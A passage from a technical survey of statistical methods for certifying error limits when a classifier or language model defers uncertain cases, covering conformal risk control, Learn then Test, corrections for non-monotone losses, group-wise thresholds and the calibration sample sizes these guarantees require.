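Deferring an error lowers this loss, but deferring a correct answer raises it. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the theorem requires the loss to be monotone for every individual case. The theorem therefore does not cover this loss, even when the accuracy-coverage curve rises steadily. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (October 2026) improves on the original method but still assumes that a more conservative choice never increases the loss.

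### Testing thresholds one at a time

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) had already offered a method that does not need monotonicity. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the limit, and it certifies the threshold if that hypothesis is rejected. The guarantee also differs from that of conformal risk control. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold's true error rate is within the limit. If δ is 5%, at most one calibration set in 20 leads to a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit.

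Another way to account for testing many thresholds, besides the Bonferroni correction, is *fixed-sequence testing*, which tests thresholds in an order chosen in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains why this needs no further correction. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

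This argument holds even when the curve is not monotone, but the search can then stop too early. With score A and a 5% limit, a search that starts at 10% coverage would probably fail at once and never reach the safe threshold at 60%. The 2021 paper therefore allows several starting points, each with an equal share of δ.

### Lowering the limit

Two of the 2026 methods keep the expected-loss approach but lower the limit to allow for losses that are not monotone. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, bases the reduction on *stability*, which measures how much the loss changes when one case is removed from the data used to choose the threshold. If removing a case raises the expected loss by at most β, a method that meets a limit of α − β on the full data also meets a limit of α without that case.

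For deferral, Angelopoulos sorts the cases by confidence and lets K be the largest number of places by which removing any one case moves the cut-off. The bound is:

- β ≤ 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

With 1,000 calibration cases, a 10% limit and an average K of 3, this gives 0.005. K tends to be small if the error rate crosses the limit once and moves clearly away from it. It can be large if the error rate stays close to the limit over a long stretch, because removing one case may then shift the cut-off substantially.

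Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy on the kept predictions. The estimated β was 0.006. Over 100 resamplings, accuracy was just under 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test was much more conservative, as expected of a method with a high-probability guarantee, and its results varied more.

This result has two limitations. First, Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the calibration data and left a proof that this estimate is reliable to future work. Second, β applies to a loss averaged over all cases, including deferred ones, so without the correction, the error rate among kept predictions can exceed the limit by up to β divided by coverage. The published corollary omits this division. With a β of 0.006, the excess could reach 1 percentage point at 60% coverage and 6 points at 10%.

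Aldirawi and colleagues instead calculate a penalty from the number of thresholds m and the number of calibration cases n:

- D = B × √(log(2m) / (2n)) + B / (2 × √(2n × log(2m)))

They prove that the expected loss is at most α + D, so lowering the target to α − D keeps the expected loss at or below α if the strictest threshold meets the lower target. With 100 thresholds and losses between 0 and 1, D is 5.6 points for 1,000 calibration cases and 1.8 points for 10,000. Doubling the number of thresholds adds only 0.4 points with 1,000 cases. They also prove that a penalty of smaller order than D would not be enough for this selection rule in general.

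Such a penalty substantially limits how many cases can be deferred. In the linear constraint, it requires coverage × (α − error rate) to be at least D. With an error limit α of 10%, 1,000 calibration cases and 100 thresholds, even a threshold with no errors would have to keep at least 56% of all cases.

### Forcing the loss to be monotone

The original 2022 paper proposed a different fix, replacing each case's loss with its worst value at the current threshold or any stricter one. This makes the loss monotone, so the guarantee applies. A milder version applies the same replacement to the average loss curve, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited calibration data.

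Aldirawi and colleagues compared both versions with their penalty on object detection in photographs, where the loss combined missed objects with a term for reporting too many. The limit was 33%, and they used 2,500 calibration images and 3,000 random splits.

| Method | Splits with test loss above the limit | Average number of reported objects |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 48% | 5.1 |
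| Each case's loss forced to be monotone | 2% | 12.6 |
| Statistical penalty | 1% | 8.7 |

Forcing only the average curve to be monotone also led to losses above the limit in 48% of splits. A method whose average loss is right at the limit will exceed it in about half of the splits, so this does not mean that the expected-loss guarantee failed. The penalty lowered the limit to about 29%, but the measured loss at the fallback threshold was about 32%, so the condition for its exact guarantee probably did not hold either.

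*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* applied the milder version to language models, with a 15% limit on errors among accepted answers. Averaged over two models, 14.3% of accepted answers were wrong on CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text, and 13.8% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The system accepted 46.2% of answers on CoQA and 58.7% on MedMCQA.

| Version | CoQA: splits over the limit | CoQA: answers accepted | MedMCQA: splits over the limit | MedMCQA: answers accepted |
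|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss left as it is | 65% | 55.7% | 72% | 69.4% |
| Average curve forced to be monotone | 13% | 46.2% | 8% | 58.7% |
| Each answer's loss forced to be monotone | 0% | 12.8% | 0% | 18.9% |

The last version is so strict because it replaces the actual loss with the worst case over stricter thresholds. A stricter threshold could always defer a correct answer and remove its credit, so correct answers no longer offset errors.

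The published formulas do not fully match these results. The milder version requires every stricter threshold to pass, including the one that keeps a single answer. At that threshold, a correct answer earns a credit of 0.15, but the method adds a correction of about 0.85 for finite data, so no threshold could pass unless at least six of the most confident answers were tied. The search probably skipped the strictest thresholds, and the last version would also need to skip them. The threshold where the search starts should be fixed in advance and reported.

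### Does choosing from a grid need its own correction?

Fixed-sequence testing does not need a correction for multiple tests, because it stops at the first failure. A rule that tests every threshold and takes the loosest one that passes does need a correction, even if the true curve is monotone, because it may choose an unsafe threshold that passed by luck.

Suppose the true error rate is only just above the limit at every threshold, and each test has a 5% chance of a false pass. With two thresholds, one keeping half as many cases as the other, the chance that at least one passes is about 8%. With ten evenly spaced thresholds, it is about 17%. Both chances are above 5%, though they are below the Bonferroni bounds of 10% and 50% because the tests share cases.

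*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (July 2026) uses such a rule. From 100 thresholds, it picks the loosest one whose *Clopper–Pearson bound*, an exact upper confidence limit on the error rate, is at most 10%. It corrects for the number of groups but not for the number of thresholds. The common threshold's violation rate, mentioned earlier, is 9% to 11%, above the intended 5%.

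Noise in the test data explains this excess better than the paper's suggestion that a small calibration set makes the bound loose, since a loose bound should produce fewer failures. Each trial split the questions into two equal halves, so the test error rate was about as noisy as the calibration error rate. A threshold that only just passes calibration would then have a test error rate above 10% in roughly 12% of trials, even if the grid had no effect. In the August question-answering study, a method using the same kind of bound exceeded the limit in only 1% to 3% of splits.

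The extra risk from the grid may therefore be small in practice, but a formal guarantee still has to account for it. Geifman and El-Yaniv partly did so in 2017 with a binary search, which tests about log₂ n thresholds and divides δ by that number. With 5,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10, the search makes 13 tests. For a 2% error limit and a δ of 0.1%, the classifier kept 84.7% of test images and misclassified 1.5% of those it kept. Their proof sketch treats each threshold as fixed, although the search uses earlier results to choose every threshold after the first.

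### One threshold per group

A guarantee for the whole population does not necessarily hold for each subgroup. In the earlier example with groups A and B, deferral left an overall error rate of 4.2%, within a 5% limit, while 30% of the kept predictions for group B were wrong. Calibration within each subgroup would prevent deferral from lowering that subgroup's accuracy, but a limit on each group's error rate can be tested without such calibration.

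The July method arranges groups in a tree, with all questions at the top and narrower groups below. It sets a threshold for each group and divides δ by the number of groups. The method first checks a question against the threshold of its narrowest group. If the question does not pass, or if that group has no certified threshold, the method moves to the next broader group. It calibrates each broader threshold only on questions that the narrower ones did not accept, because only those questions will reach it.

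The most striking failure of a common threshold came in an experiment where the mix of groups differed between the calibration and test data. The calibration data had equal shares of easy, medium and hard science questions from ARC Challenge, but half of the test questions were hard and 17% were easy. The table shows how often the overall error rate exceeded 10%.

| Model | One common threshold | Separate threshold for each difficulty group |
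|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

Qwen's average error rate with the common threshold was 9.9%, so the 47% reflects an error rate close to the limit rather than far above it. The separate thresholds in this table were also set without the tree or the correction for several groups. The full method's zero violations for Qwen and Llama, and the loss of 22 to 37 points of coverage mentioned earlier, come from the experiment without a shift. For Qwen, about 11 of the 37 points came from the correction for several groups, and most of the rest from calibrating groups separately.

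The method seems to help mainly by deferring more questions. When the researchers tightened a common threshold until it kept as many questions as the full method, the two protected the worst group about equally well in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, Gemma under the shifted mix, the worst group exceeded the limit in 8.6% of trials with the common threshold and 5.4% with the full method. But an operator would not know in advance how far to tighten a common threshold, whereas the full method sets its thresholds from the calibration data.

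The groups are also unusual because the researchers defined difficulty by the same confidence score they used for deferral. When they used another model's score, the common threshold still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials under the shifted mix. Neither definition tests groups of people. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen and Gemma could not meet the limit at any useful threshold and answered nothing.

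When a small group has no certified threshold of its own, using a broader group's threshold restores some coverage but gives the small group weaker protection. The broader threshold limits the average error rate over all the questions it is applied to, so the small group's error rate can still be above the limit.

### How many kept cases a guarantee needs

The number of labelled cases limits all of the high-probability methods. Suppose a system makes no errors on n kept calibration cases. If the true error rate were α, the chance of this would be (1 − α)ⁿ. To certify an error rate of at most α with a confidence of 1 − δ, that chance must be no more than δ:

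- n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

A 10% limit on the error rate with 95% confidence requires at least 29 kept cases. If five groups split the 5% chance of a failed guarantee equally, each gets 1% and needs at least 44 kept cases. Any observed errors raise these numbers.

| Errors among kept cases | Kept cases needed, one group | Kept cases needed in each of five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 | 46 | 64 |
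| 2 | 61 | 81 |

A Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds would raise the values in the first row to 73 and 88. Fixed-sequence testing avoids that increase, but it has to start at a threshold that keeps enough cases, or it will stop at the first test. Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that kept fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images in their ImageNet experiment, which had a 15% limit and a δ of 10%. The July method admits groups with as few as 30 calibration cases, but with five groups it could not certify one that small even if the model made no errors.

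These are minimum numbers for a model that happens to make almost no errors. If a subgroup's true error rate is 5%, a single test needs nearly 200 kept cases for an 80% chance of certifying that the rate is below 10%.

Deferral and small subgroup size each multiply the amount of calibration data required. If a subgroup makes up 2% of the population and the system keeps 20% of its cases, getting 44 kept cases from the subgroup takes about 11,000 calibration cases sampled at random from the population. Collecting labels directly from the subgroup would reduce that to about 220.
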